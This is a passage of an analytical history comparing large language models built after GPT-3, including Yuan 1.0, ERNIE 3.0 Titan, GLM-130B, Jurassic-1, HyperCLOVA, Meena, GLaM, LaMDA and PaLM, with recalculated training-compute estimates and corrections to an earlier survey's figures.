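Inspur's Yuan 1.0 followed in October 2021, with 245.7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues call GPT-3 "a milestone" and set out to make a similar model cheaper to train, starting with the time processors lose waiting for one another. When a network with many layers is divided among groups of processors, some groups sit idle until earlier ones finish. Wider layers give each processor more arithmetic to do between exchanges of data. Yuan 1.0 therefore has fewer layers than GPT-3 (76 against 96), but each layer represents a token with 16,384 numbers instead of 12,288. Training ran on 2,128 graphics processors at 45% of their theoretical top speed.

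The team also compared GPT-3's basic design with an alternative by training two models with 13 billion parameters each. One could attend only to earlier tokens, like GPT-3, while the other could attend to the whole prompt in both directions. The GPT-3 design scored slightly better without further training (56.9 against 55.8 on average over nine Chinese tasks) but worse after fine-tuning (69.1 against 72.7). Inspur chose the GPT-3 design because fine-tuning the full model would have cost too much.

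Like OpenAI, Wu and colleagues asked people to tell their model's writing from human writing. The participants were right 49% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-3's news articles. The team also reports that Yuan 1.0 reached a lower training loss than GPT-3, 1.64 against 1.73, but that comparison means little because loss depends on the language and on how a program divides the text into tokens.

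Their compute comparison needs a correction too. They report 4,095 petaflop/s-days for Yuan 1.0 and 3,640 for GPT-3, and Ding and Xiao cite the figure as evidence that some Chinese models matched or surpassed GPT-3. But Wu and colleagues multiplied parameters and tokens by 8 instead of 6 to include recalculated intermediate results, which the figure for GPT-3 leaves out. Applying the same formula to both models gives

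6 × 245.7 billion × 180 billion = 2.65 × 10^23 FLOP

for Yuan 1.0. This is about 3,070 petaflop/s-days, or 85% of GPT-3's total.

### ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, announced in December 2021 with 260 billion parameters, drew more of its design from the ERNIE models that Baidu had been building since 2019. Titan consists of one large shared network that feeds two small ones, one for understanding text and one for writing it. Besides predicting the next token, it was trained to fill in hidden phrases, put shuffled sentences back in order and recover facts from a database. It was also trained to tell real passages from ones that an earlier ERNIE model had written, so that it could rank its own output by credibility.

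GPT-3 influenced the size of Baidu's models. Sun and colleagues open their summary by saying that GPT-3 had shown what larger language models could achieve. Baidu's models grew from 10 billion parameters in July 2021 to 260 billion in December, with Titan. Titan's main network represents each token with 12,288 numbers, the same as GPT-3.

Sun and colleagues at Baidu calculate that training GPT-3 on 2,048 V100s would take 28 days at half the processors' top speed. Ding and Xiao misread this as an estimate for Titan, equivalent to about 3,634 petaflop/s-days, almost exactly GPT-3's total. The close match therefore isn't evidence of how much compute Titan used. Titan would have had to train on about 200 billion tokens to equal GPT-3's compute. It was still in training when Baidu published the paper, and Sun and colleagues called it insufficiently trained.

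### GLM-130B

The last model of the period, GLM-130B, came from Tsinghua and its spin-off company Zhipu AI. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe their goal as an open model "at least as good as GPT-3". They trained it from 6 May to 3 July 2022 and released it in August.

Its training method came from Wen Hui, the Wu Dao 1.0 text model. A program removes stretches of text, and the model reads what remains in both directions, then fills the gaps. In training, 70% of these passages had one long gap at the end, which made the task close to ordinary continuation, and the rest had short gaps in the middle. Separately, 5% of the training tokens came from tasks with written instructions.

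The team set the model's size by taking GPT-3's 12,288 numbers per token and adding as many layers as would fit on one server with eight 40-gigabyte processors. At 2 bytes each, the 130 billion parameters take up 260 of the server's 320 gigabytes of memory.

OpenAI had not disclosed how it kept GPT-3's training stable, so the researchers had to find their own method. More than 30 trial runs failed, often because the loss suddenly shot up. They traced many of these failures to the part of the network that turns tokens into lists of numbers, where the updates were far larger than elsewhere. Shrinking those updates to a tenth of their size removed most of the spikes in the loss.

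GLM-130B read 400 billion tokens, so its training compute was

6 × 130 billion × 400 billion = 3.12 × 10^23 FLOP,

practically the same as GPT-3's. It scored 0.9% higher than GPT-3 on the MMLU exams, where Gopher was already far ahead of both.

### Recalculating the survey's figures

Ding and Xiao's survey is valuable for its breadth and its interviews with researchers, but its training compute figures are unreliable. The table compares those figures with estimates from the 6ND formula for five dense models.

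| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP by formula | Share of GPT-3's compute | FLOP in Ding and Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | 2.6 billion | 63 billion | 9.8 × 10^20 | 0.3% | 6.5 × 10^20 |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 40 billion | 5.0 × 10^22 | 16% | 5.8 × 10^22 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 10 billion | 375 billion | 2.25 × 10^22 | 7% | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 245.7 billion | 180 billion | 2.65 × 10^23 | 85% | 4.1 × 10^23 |
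| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.12 × 10^23 | 99% | 4.6 × 10^22 |

Ding and Xiao's figure for ERNIE 3.0, Titan's smaller predecessor, is off by a factor of about 9,000. Their figure for GLM-130B is nearly seven times too low, probably because they counted 96 processors where Tsinghua had 96 servers with eight processors each. For Yuan 1.0, they seem to have copied the digits of 4,095 without converting petaflop/s-days to FLOP. Their figure for Titan in the same column, 4.2 × 10^22, contradicts their statement that it matched GPT-3.

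The recalculated figures suggest that Yuan 1.0 came close to GPT-3 in October 2021, seventeen months after the GPT-3 paper, and that GLM-130B matched it in mid-2022, although parameter counts suggest that China overtook GPT-3 within a year. Compute seems to have been a constraint. Alibaba had planned to train PLUG, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, for 120 days but stopped after 35. PanGu-α's large size and short training also fit the advice of the time to favour parameters over data.

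### What the Chinese groups worked out for themselves

The idea of building a very large next-token model and testing it with a few examples came to these groups from OpenAI. The papers on CPM, PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0 all present it that way. Some of the training settings also came from OpenAI. One, β2, controls how quickly older updates fade from one of the Adam optimizer's running averages. Its usual value is 0.999, but OpenAI used 0.95 for GPT-3, together with a weight decay of 0.1, which pulls parameters gently towards zero. Yuan 1.0, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, GLM-130B and the largest PanGu-α model all used the same two values. The smallest PanGu-α model used 0.999 and 0.01, so the team evidently switched to GPT-3's values for the largest one.

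The groups did much more of their own work on data. The PanGu-α team reduced 80 terabytes of raw material to 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text, and Inspur cut more than 850 terabytes to 5 terabytes. Both drew heavily on Common Crawl, as OpenAI had, but almost nothing in OpenAI's English collection would have helped them. GLM-130B is a partial exception, because half of its training text was English, from a public dataset called the Pile.

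Huawei's chips and software are the strongest case for a separate technical base, but such cases were uncommon. Ding and Xiao found that only 3 of 26 models were explicitly trained without Nvidia processors. Their examples include ERNIE 3.0 Titan, although it used Nvidia V100s at Baidu as well as Ascend chips at Peng Cheng Laboratory. Another is BaGuaLu, a mixture-of-experts model that BAAI, Tsinghua and Alibaba trained on a Chinese supercomputer in 2022. PanGu-α shows that a group could run a model of GPT-3's size without Nvidia processors, but if training stopped at 40 billion tokens, it remains unproven that the group could have completed training on GPT-3's scale.

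With state support, BAAI and Peng Cheng Laboratory, both founded in 2018, could bring together money, computers and university researchers on a scale that ordinary research grants did not allow. They might well have built large language models eventually without OpenAI's example, which points towards overdetermination. But GPT-3 gave them a reason to hurry. OpenAI did not offer its service in China, and a BAAI expert warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models turned into a strategic resource.

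Little evidence suggests that any Chinese group was already working toward GPT-3's scale in May 2020. When CPM came out six months later, Zhang and colleagues believed that its 2.6 billion parameters made it the largest Chinese language model. They could have been unaware of a secret project, just as people outside DeepMind were unaware of Gopher. According to Irving, DeepMind began scaling before the GPT-3 paper. A similar first-hand account from Tsinghua, Huawei or Baidu would change the conclusion about the Chinese models, but the published dates and designs suggest that work on them began in response to OpenAI.

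## AI21's Jurassic-1 and Naver's HyperCLOVA

Two companies that were neither Chinese nor among the largest American-owned labs also announced models of GPT-3's size in 2021. Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, presented HyperCLOVA on 25 May, a year after the GPT-3 paper. AI21 Labs, a start-up in Tel Aviv, released Jurassic-1 in August. Both companies acknowledged that they had started from OpenAI's method. AI21 changed the shape of the network, and both changed how they split text into tokens.

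### Jurassic-1

Stanford professor Yoav Shoham, entrepreneur Ori Goshen, and Amnon Shashua, head of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, founded AI21 in 2017. When Jurassic-1 came out, the company had 60 employees and had raised $35 million, according to Globes' *Shashua's A121 Labs launches NLP model to rival GPT-3*. AI21 had been selling a writing aid called Wordtune since 2020.

Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021), in *Jurassic-1*, write that GPT-3 inspired their models, and they followed it closely. They trained the larger of their two models, J1-Jumbo, on 300 billion tokens, with GPT-3's learning rate and batch size, and partly imitated the make-up of its training text. The usual formula gives

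6 × 178 billion × 300 billion = 3.20 × 10^23 FLOP,

2% more than GPT-3. The main differences are in the network's shape and vocabulary.

| | GPT-3 | J1-Jumbo |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 96 | 76 |
| Numbers per token | 12,288 | 13,824 |
| Parameters in the layers | 173.9 billion | 174.3 billion |
| Items in the vocabulary | 50,000 | 256,000 |
| Parameters for the vocabulary | 0.6 billion | 3.6 billion |

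VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* pointed out that Jurassic-1 had 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3. Almost all of the extra parameters are in the vocabulary table, which holds a list of numbers for each possible token. The two models' layers are within 0.2% of each other in size. *New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum post, remarked that Jurassic-1 hardly went beyond GPT-3, although earlier trends had pointed to a successor at least ten times larger. But AI21 had deliberately aimed for GPT-3's size.

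### Choosing depth and width

A transformer's depth is its number of layers, L, and its width, d, is how many numbers stand for each token. Leaving out the vocabulary, it has about

N = 12Ld²

parameters. With a fixed number of parameters, a designer can add layers only by making them narrower. Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI had found that this choice made little difference in networks with more than six layers. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, disagreed. Their team at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem included Shashua and Or Sharir, who later co-wrote the Jurassic-1 paper.

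They used a measure called separation rank. Suppose one splits the tokens of a passage into two groups, A and B. If the network's output is a function of A multiplied by a function of B, the rank is 1, and the network cannot take account of whether A and B fit together. Otherwise, the output is a sum of several such products, and the rank is the smallest number of products needed. A network with a higher rank can represent more complicated relations between the two groups.

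Each layer uses its input three times when it computes attention, so the number of inputs that a network can combine grows roughly as 3^L. Levine and colleagues proved that two different rules follow:

- When L is below log₃ d, the logarithm of the separation rank grows roughly as 3^L × log d. Extra layers help far more than extra width.
- When L is above log₃ d, it grows roughly as L × d. The width now limits how much of the mixing the network can hold, and depth and width matter about equally.

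The proofs concern a simplified network without normalisation and some other standard operations, so they do not give a usable depth for a real model. For that, the team trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and up to about 600 million parameters. For each pair of neighbouring depths, they looked for the width at which the deeper network began to win. It grew exponentially with depth, as the theory predicted, and the fitted line was

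ln d = 5.04 + 0.0555L.

For 80 layers, this gives a width of about 13,100 and 165 billion parameters, close to GPT-3's size. GPT-3's 96 layers would suit a network with about 1.2 trillion parameters. Levine and colleagues therefore concluded that GPT-3 was too deep and would have done better with fewer, wider layers.

This was a long extrapolation, because GPT-3 has nearly 300 times as many parameters as the largest network they trained. The proofs also imply only that extra layers lose their advantage. The evidence that extra layers can do harm, making a network too deep, comes from the experiments.

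AI21 followed the advice but used 76 layers instead of 80 to suit the hardware. As with Yuan 1.0, fewer and wider layers made better use of the processors. On the same hardware, Lieber and colleagues measured speed gains of only 1.5% in training but up to 23% in generating text. They did not train a 96-layer version on the same data, so they could not show that the new shape also made the model more accurate.

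### A vocabulary of 256,000 items

A language model represents text as tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. AI21 gave Jurassic-1 a vocabulary five times as large as GPT-3's and allowed tokens to span multiple words, so "Higgs boson" and "bank accounts" are single tokens in Jurassic-1 but at least two each in GPT-3. Longer tokens mean that fewer are needed to represent a text. Across several collections of English text, Jurassic-1 used 0.163 tokens per byte, 28% fewer than GPT-3's 0.227.

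Because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, it needs less to process a text that is split into fewer tokens. Lieber and colleagues estimated that the vocabulary alone made Jurassic-1 up to 1.4 times as fast on a given text, and the vocabulary and new shape together made it nearly 1.8 times as fast. The same 2,048-token context window also held 39% more text. Since 300 billion of AI21's tokens covered more text than 300 billion of OpenAI's, Jurassic-1 was trained on more text than GPT-3 with almost the same training compute. The larger vocabulary required a larger vocabulary table, but the table accounts for only 2% of the model's parameters.

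### Equal to GPT-3, and for sale

AI21 tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI's documentation did not give the models' sizes, so AI21 inferred from their scores that the one called Davinci was the full GPT-3.

On ten tasks with no examples in the prompt, Jurassic-1 (J1-Jumbo) and GPT-3 (Davinci) both averaged 66.7%. GPT-3 was ahead on five tasks, Jurassic-1 on three, and they tied on two. Jurassic-1's biggest lead, 62.8% against 57.4%, was a difference of 15 answers on a test with only 277 questions. Small differences mean little here, because trivial changes such as writing "Q:" instead of "Question:" moved Jurassic-1's score on one set of science questions between 47.5% and 49.7%.

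Jurassic-1 predicted text better on 16 of 19 collections, including legal texts, emails and computer code. The team compared the probability that each model gave to real documents, measured per byte so that the different vocabularies would not distort the result. Some of the lead may reflect differences in training data, since AI21 says only that its training text came from public sources.

AI21 sold access through an online platform, AI21 Studio. Customers sent text and received a continuation, while AI21 kept the model's parameters. They could also order a customised version from as few as 50 to 100 examples, according to AI21 Labs' *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*. OpenAI still had a waiting list, and Goshen told CTech, in *AI21 Labs looking to challenge OpenAI in language model race*, that AI21 was the first company to do without one. A faster model is useful to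 a business that pays for computation each time a customer uses it, even if the model is no more accurate.

The finished Jurassic-1 closely matches GPT-3 in compute and ability. Most of its recipe came from OpenAI, apart from the shape and the vocabulary. The theory behind the shape appeared in June 2020, a month after the GPT-3 paper, so some of that research had probably started before the paper came out. AI21 did not originate the bet on size. Lieber and colleagues argue that radical advances in language processing need more than bigger networks, then concede that "size does matter" and present Jurassic-1 as a baseline. The timing also points to OpenAI's influence. According to *AI21 Labs Trains 178-Billion-Parameter Language Model Using Amazon EC2 P4d Instances, PyTorch* (2021), AI21 set itself the goal of training the model in 2021, which was at least seven months after the GPT-3 paper.

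### HyperCLOVA and "AI sovereignty"

Naver named GPT-3 as its target from the start. On 8 October 2020 it announced that it was building a supercomputer and would use it to develop Korean and Japanese models that surpassed GPT-3 (Lee, 2020, *Naver Builds Supercomputer... Strengthening AI Technology Competitiveness*). In a later Naver news release, Jung-woo Ha, head of Naver's AI lab, dated the company's concentrated investment in very large models to the second half of 2020. In a notice for a talk at Seoul National University, he linked HyperCLOVA to the worldwide rush to invest in the kind of AI that GPT-3 had made prominent.

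The supercomputer began operating that October. Five months is a short time to plan, buy and install such a machine, so Naver may have wanted one before it knew about GPT-3. If so, GPT-3 had more influence on how Naver used its chips than on its decision to buy them.

In May 2021, Naver presented HyperCLOVA as a way to achieve "AI sovereignty" for Korea, because the world's large models worked mainly in English or Chinese. Seok-Keun Jeong, who ran Naver's AI division, said the company wanted technological independence from global firms. According to Ko (2021), in *Pangyo Technovalley Weekly News*, he also argued that Korea had to do more than use and catch up with technology that others had already made public. BAAI's worry about a "technological blockade" was similar. Naver had commercial reasons too, and had been using HyperCLOVA in its search engine since 6 May to correct typing errors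 and suggest search terms.

### 204 billion parameters announced, 82 billion tested

Naver announced a model with 204 billion parameters. The paper by Kim and colleagues, published four months later, evaluates eight smaller models, the largest with 82 billion. The team wanted to study sizes that the GPT-3 paper had skipped, between OpenAI's models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

In the main tests, the 82-billion-parameter model had read 150 billion tokens. That makes

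6 × 82 billion × 150 billion = 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP,

or 23% of GPT-3's training compute. A version for Naver's own applications read 300 billion tokens, which brings the share to 47%.

The training compute of the 204-billion-parameter model is uncertain. The 560 billion tokens in Naver's announcement are the size of the text collection, and the models in the paper were trained on only part of it. The shorter run for the 82-billion-parameter model took 13.4 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 processors. At the same pace, a model with 204 billion parameters would need about 67 days to train on 300 billion tokens. Naver therefore had time for a run larger than GPT-3's between October and May, but the announcement does not show that it completed one. In VentureBeat's *Naver's large language model is powering shopping recommendations*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw HyperCLOVA as part of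 a trend of countries asserting their own AI capacity, but was waiting for details on whether it matched GPT-3.

### Korean text and Korean tokens

Korean made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text, so Naver had to assemble its own.

| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 273.6 billion | 49% |
| Online communities | 83.3 billion | 15% |
| News | 73.8 billion | 13% |
| Comments | 41.1 billion | 7% |
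| Questions and answers | 27.3 billion | 5% |
| English and Japanese Wikipedia | 5.2 billion | 1% |
| Other collections | 57.5 billion | 10% |

Ordinary users wrote about three quarters of HyperCLOVA's training text, much of it on Naver's own services. A foreign lab could not easily have obtained this text, though it could have copied the network's design from a published paper.

Korean also needed a different way of making tokens. GPT-3's method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the pair that most often occurs together. This suits English, where a letter is one byte, but a Korean character takes three bytes, and Korean words carry attached particles and endings that mark their grammatical role. Naver therefore used a program to split each sentence into its smallest meaningful parts, then applied byte-pair encoding within those parts.

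Kim and colleagues tested Naver's method on models with 1.3 billion parameters. The model using it answered 55.3% of questions about a passage exactly right, compared with 51.3% for the model using GPT-3's method. The score for sorting news headlines by topic rose from 48.3 to 58.7. A third method, which starts from whole characters, scored only 23.9 because some characters were missing from its vocabulary. One of them appears in the Korean word for "project", so the model could not read headlines about projects. Translation from Korean into English got slightly worse with Naver's method.

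Kim and colleagues otherwise largely followed OpenAI's method. They used GPT-3's architecture, and their six smallest models have the same learning rates as the OpenAI models nearest in size. The results also resemble OpenAI's. With a few examples in the prompt, accuracy on film reviews rose from 73.1% for the smallest model to 88.2% for the largest, though an older model fine-tuned for the task scored 89.7%. Translation into English was poor at every size, perhaps because the training text contained so little English.

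Owning its model gave Naver a practical benefit as well as a national one, because it could use p-tuning. In this technique, a small extra network learns which numbers to feed into the language model in place of a written prompt, while the language model's own parameters stay fixed. Training the small network requires calculations through the large model's internals, which customers of OpenAI's service could not do. With p-tuning, a HyperCLOVA model with 39 billion parameters scored 93.0% on the film reviews, compared with 91.1% for the best fine-tuned system.

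HyperCLOVA is harder to judge than Jurassic-1 as a finished model, because Naver published results only for versions that used less than half of GPT-3's compute. Its data and tokens are original, but its architecture, Naver's ambition for it and the date the project started can all be traced to OpenAI.

### Money, chips and skill

AI21 rented its processors from Amazon, so it is possible to estimate what it spent. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second. If AI21 kept 800 of them busy at 40% of that speed, a plausible rate, J1-Jumbo would have taken

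3.2 × 10^23 / (800 × 312 trillion × 0.4) = 3.2 million seconds,

or 37 days. The list price for eight A100s was $32.77 an hour, according to Amazon Web Services (2023), which makes about $2.9 million. The actual bill may have been larger, since Lieber and colleagues mention using more than 800 processors "over many months". Three months at list price would cost about $7 million, a fifth of all the money AI21 had raised, although large customers often get discounts.

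This was expensive for a start-up but within reach. Better chips helped, because an A100's top speed is two and a half times that of the V100s OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Free software helped too. Both companies built on Nvidia's Megatron-LM code for dividing a model among processors, and AI21 also used Microsoft's DeepSpeed. They still needed skilled engineers. AI21 had to deal with hardware failures, numbers too large for the processors' format and attention heads that did nothing. AI21 could draw on theorists at the Hebrew University, and Naver had published 43 papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 alone.

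By the summer of 2021, both AI21, a well-funded start-up, and Naver, a large national internet company, could attempt a model of GPT-3's size. It is uncertain how many others could have, because a company that tried and failed had little reason to announce it. Still, the spread of money, chips and skill makes it more likely that somebody would eventually have built such a model without OpenAI. It doesn't show that AI21 or Naver would have done so, since neither is known to have aimed for that scale before the GPT-3 paper.

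## Google from Meena to PaLM

Google is the most likely of OpenAI's rivals to have developed large language models independently. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and it designed its own chips, the TPUs. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, it announced Meena, a chatbot trained with more than a third as much compute as GPT-3. Google's researchers, who worked largely separately from DeepMind's, then built three mixture-of-experts models (GShard, Switch Transformer and GLaM) and a dialogue model (LaMDA). In April 2022 they published PaLM, a dense model trained with eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

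### Meena's long training run

Meena has 2.6 billion parameters, 1.5% as many as GPT-3. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained it to predict the next token of a reply, using 867 million exchanges from public social media. Each exchange contains a reply and up to seven earlier turns.

Such a small model used so much compute because it trained for so long. The data came to only 61 billion tokens, but by the team's count Meena went through them 164 times in 30 days on 1,024 TPUv3 chips, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. That is roughly 3,800 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 read fewer than two. The usual formula gives

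6 × 2.6 billion × 10 trillion = 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is too high, because Meena, like T5, has separate parts for reading and writing. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) had access to Google's measurements of the chips' speed, and their paper *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* put the total at 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP, or 36% of GPT-3's.

Meena's 10 trillion training tokens probably include a lot of padding. Each update covered 16,384 exchanges, and the team's figure of 4 million tokens per second makes sense only if every exchange counts as 256 tokens, the maximum length. The average was closer to 70. The chips also had to process the blank positions, which increased the compute but not the amount of training text.

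Adiwardana and colleagues made Meena about as large as the memory of one chip core allowed. A bigger model would have needed splitting across chips, which Google had already done for T5. Meena's compute would have been enough to train a dense model with about 62 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-3. Google therefore had enough computing power in 2019 to build something much closer to GPT-3.

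The team wanted to know whether a chatbot needed hand-built components or they could "simply take an end-to-end model and make it bigger". They trained versions that differed in size, design and length of training, and measured each one's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. People then chatted with the versions and judged whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the average of those two scores. The best version scored 72%, or 79% with a filter and better settings for choosing replies. Humans scored 86%, and Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize five times, scored 56%. Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that lower perplexity might be enough to reach the human score.

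OpenAI was pursuing a similar idea at the time. Meena's training run dates from December 2019, a month before OpenAI published its scaling laws, so the Google team did not get the idea from that paper. Both groups knew GPT-2, however. Google tested its version of the idea only on conversation, and the Meena team did not report giving the model a few worked examples of a translation or an exam question.

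### A trillion parameters, few of them in use

Google also made its models larger by using a mixture of experts. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had applied the technique to language in 2017. In April 2020, a month before the GPT-3 paper, Google trained GShard, a translation model with 600 billion parameters. It used about 1.5 billion of them for each token, and Patterson and colleagues put its training compute at 1.33 × 10^22 FLOP, 4% of GPT-3's.

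*Switch Transformers* (Fedus and Zoph, 2021) came next and simplified how such a model chooses its experts, sending each token to one expert where earlier designs had used two or more. Fedus and Zoph based the network on T5, trained it on the same web pages, and reported a fourfold speed-up over the largest T5. The biggest version has about 1.5 trillion parameters. Its training run in October 2020 took 8.22 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's compute.

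"Switch Transformers" came out after the GPT-3 paper, but GPT-3 seems to have had little to do with the project. Fedus and Zoph were trying to train T5 with less compute, and they tested the result mainly by fine-tuning it. The model was weak by GPT-3's standards. After fine-tuning, it answered 47.5% of TriviaQA's questions, while GPT-3 answered 68.0% with a single example in the prompt.

GLaM, from December 2021, is a different case. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *GLaM*, kept the experts but gave up the T5 design for a next-token model like GPT-3. After the attention step in each layer, a transformer runs every token separately through a feed-forward network. In every other layer of GLaM, 64 feed-forward networks take the place of one, and these are the experts. For each token,

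1. a small gating network gives all 64 experts a score;
2. the two experts with the highest scores process the token;
3. the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

An extra term in the loss penalises the gate for sending too many tokens to a few experts. GLaM has 1.2 trillion parameters and uses 96.6 billion of them for each token, far more than Switch Transformer uses per token.

Du and colleagues compared GLaM with GPT-3 on 29 tests from the GPT-3 paper, leaving out translation and some artificial puzzles. With no examples, GLaM averaged 62.7 and GPT-3 averaged 56.9; with several, GLaM averaged 68.1 and GPT-3 averaged 65.2. Du and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick out good web pages, as OpenAI had done. Other parts of GLaM came from Google's earlier work. Social-media conversations collected for Meena made up 28% of the training mixture, second only to web pages.

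The headline claim was that GLaM took a third of the energy that GPT-3's training had used, 456 megawatt-hours against 1,287. It is easy to read this as a saving in arithmetic, but GLaM trained on 600 billion tokens, twice as many as GPT-3, which gives

6 × 96.6 billion × 600 billion = 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP,

slightly more than GPT-3's total. At that point the whole saving came from newer chips and better software. The experts' contribution is clearer at 280 billion tokens, when GLaM had used about half of GPT-3's compute and a sixth of its energy and already matched or beat its average scores.

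GLaM's training sometimes became unstable. When it did, the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and resumed from there, hoping that a different random sequence of text would prevent the instability. They also stored the parameters in a 32-bit format, which avoided the rounding problem that DeepMind discovered too late in Gopher.

### LaMDA

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues continued Google's dialogue work with LaMDA, which they described in *LaMDA* (January 2022). Romal Thoppilan, Jamie Hall, Apoorv Kulshreshtha and Quoc Le had also worked on Meena. The largest LaMDA is a dense next-token model with 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena.

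LaMDA's training took 57.7 days on 1,024 TPUv3 chips at 56.5% of their top speed, which is 123 trillion operations per second. Since 57.7 days is 4.99 million seconds, the total is

1,024 × 123 trillion × 0.565 × 4.99 million = 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP,

LaMDA's training used 13% more compute than GPT-3's. This was only about three times Meena's compute, because LaMDA was a much larger model but repeated its training data far less. By the 6ND formula, LaMDA's compute corresponds to about 430 billion tokens, a fraction of the 2.81 trillion in its training collection.

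Earlier dialogue models had learned from conversations alone. Thoppilan and colleagues also trained LaMDA on ordinary web documents, and they point out that it can serve as a general language model before any fine-tuning. But they put most of their effort into fine-tuning it for conversation. Paid workers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and others marked each reply as sensible, specific or interesting; further ratings covered safety. The team used these labels to train LaMDA to score its own candidate replies, so it could discard unsafe ones and choose the best of the rest. They also trained it to use a search system, a calculator and a translator before answering a factual question.

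Making LaMDA larger improved its replies but did much less for their safety and accuracy. In one test, LaMDA played Mount Everest and answered questions about the mountain. People found 65% of the fine-tuned model's messages helpful, compared with 18% for the same model without fine-tuning. Google was reluctant to release its chatbots, so outsiders had to judge them largely from its papers.

In the LaMDA paper, Thoppilan and colleagues name two inspirations: GPT-3's few-shot learning and the finding from Meena that larger dialogue models converse better. They credit OpenAI's papers for their study of scaling, and compare GPT-3's prompts to their own way of assigning LaMDA a role. LaMDA's purpose, much of its team and its measures of quality came from Meena.

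### PaLM's design

Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, announced Google's largest dense model of the period on 4 April 2022. PaLM is a dense next-token model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens. The formula gives

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion = 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP,

eight times GPT-3's compute and five times Gopher's.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Used per token | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
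|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Trained December 2019 | 2.6 billion | Up to 2.6 billion | 1.12 × 10^23 | 0.36 |
| GShard | Trained April 2020 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.33 × 10^22 | 0.04 |
| Switch Transformer | Trained October 2020 | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 billion | 8.22 × 10^22 | 0.26 |
| GLaM | Published December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.1 |
| LaMDA | Published January 2022 | 137 billion | 137 billion | 3.55 × 10^23 | 1.1 |
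| PaLM | Published April 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | 2.53 × 10^24 | 8.0 |

Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPUv4 chips in two pods. Each pod processed different passages, and then they pooled their updates. Within a pod, Google split both the passages and the network across the chips. This arrangement avoided pipelining and the idle time it causes. A system called Pathways coordinated the two pods.

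The chips ran at 57.8% of their top speed, which Narang and Chowdhery call the highest yet for a language model of this scale. That figure counts the work of recalculating intermediate results, so the share of top speed used for necessary arithmetic was lower.

A change to the transformer's layers contributed to the speed. Write x for a layer's input, A for attention and F for the feed-forward network, and leave out normalisation. An ordinary layer computes

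h = x + A(x), then y = h + F(h),

so the feed-forward network has to wait for the attention step. PaLM's layers compute

y = x + A(x) + F(x),

in which neither step needs the other's result and the software can combine their calculations.

PaLM's training text included web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and computer code. Code made up 5% of the text and languages other than English about 22%. PaLM's vocabulary keeps every space, which matters in programming, and breaks each number into single digits. Narang and Chowdhery suspected that the separate digits helped the model with arithmetic.

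### Reasoning from a few examples

PaLM beat the few-shot results of earlier large models, including GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM and DeepMind's recent Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 English tasks. These tasks match in number and kind the set that Du and colleagues had taken from the GPT-3 paper, so Google was apparently still comparing models on tests that OpenAI had chosen two years earlier. On 58 tasks from BIG-bench, PaLM with five examples did better than the average person who attempted them. Its scores were still rising steadily with model size.

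The results on reasoning were newer. Gopher's size had helped it little in mathematics and logic. Google's researchers used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples in the prompt spell out the intermediate steps and the model then does the same for a new question. With eight such examples, PaLM solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics questions on which children aged 9 to 12 average about 60%. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on 7,500 problems and combined with a calculator and a second model that checked the answers.

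Size and prompting both contributed to this result, but the comparison with GPT-3 does not show how much each one mattered. Like GPT-3, PaLM had a calculator, but it needed neither the 7,500 training problems nor the second model. It also wrote code about as well as a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's Codex, after training on one-fiftieth as much Python.

### Credits for chips

David Luan was vice-president of engineering at OpenAI, then led Google's work on large language models for about a year. In a Latent Space podcast interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he recalled waking up anxious every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3. Google had the chips and the people who had invented the underlying methods, and Shazeer had already given a talk about wanting a model with a trillion parameters. Luan assumed that OpenAI was "probably just doing duplicative research"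 and that Google would finish first.

After moving to Google, Luan came to believe that it had not beaten OpenAI because of how Google Brain, its main AI research group, distributed its chips. Researchers received credits to spend on computing time in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with supply and demand. Anyone who wanted a giant run had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. He thinks Google would have beaten OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs.

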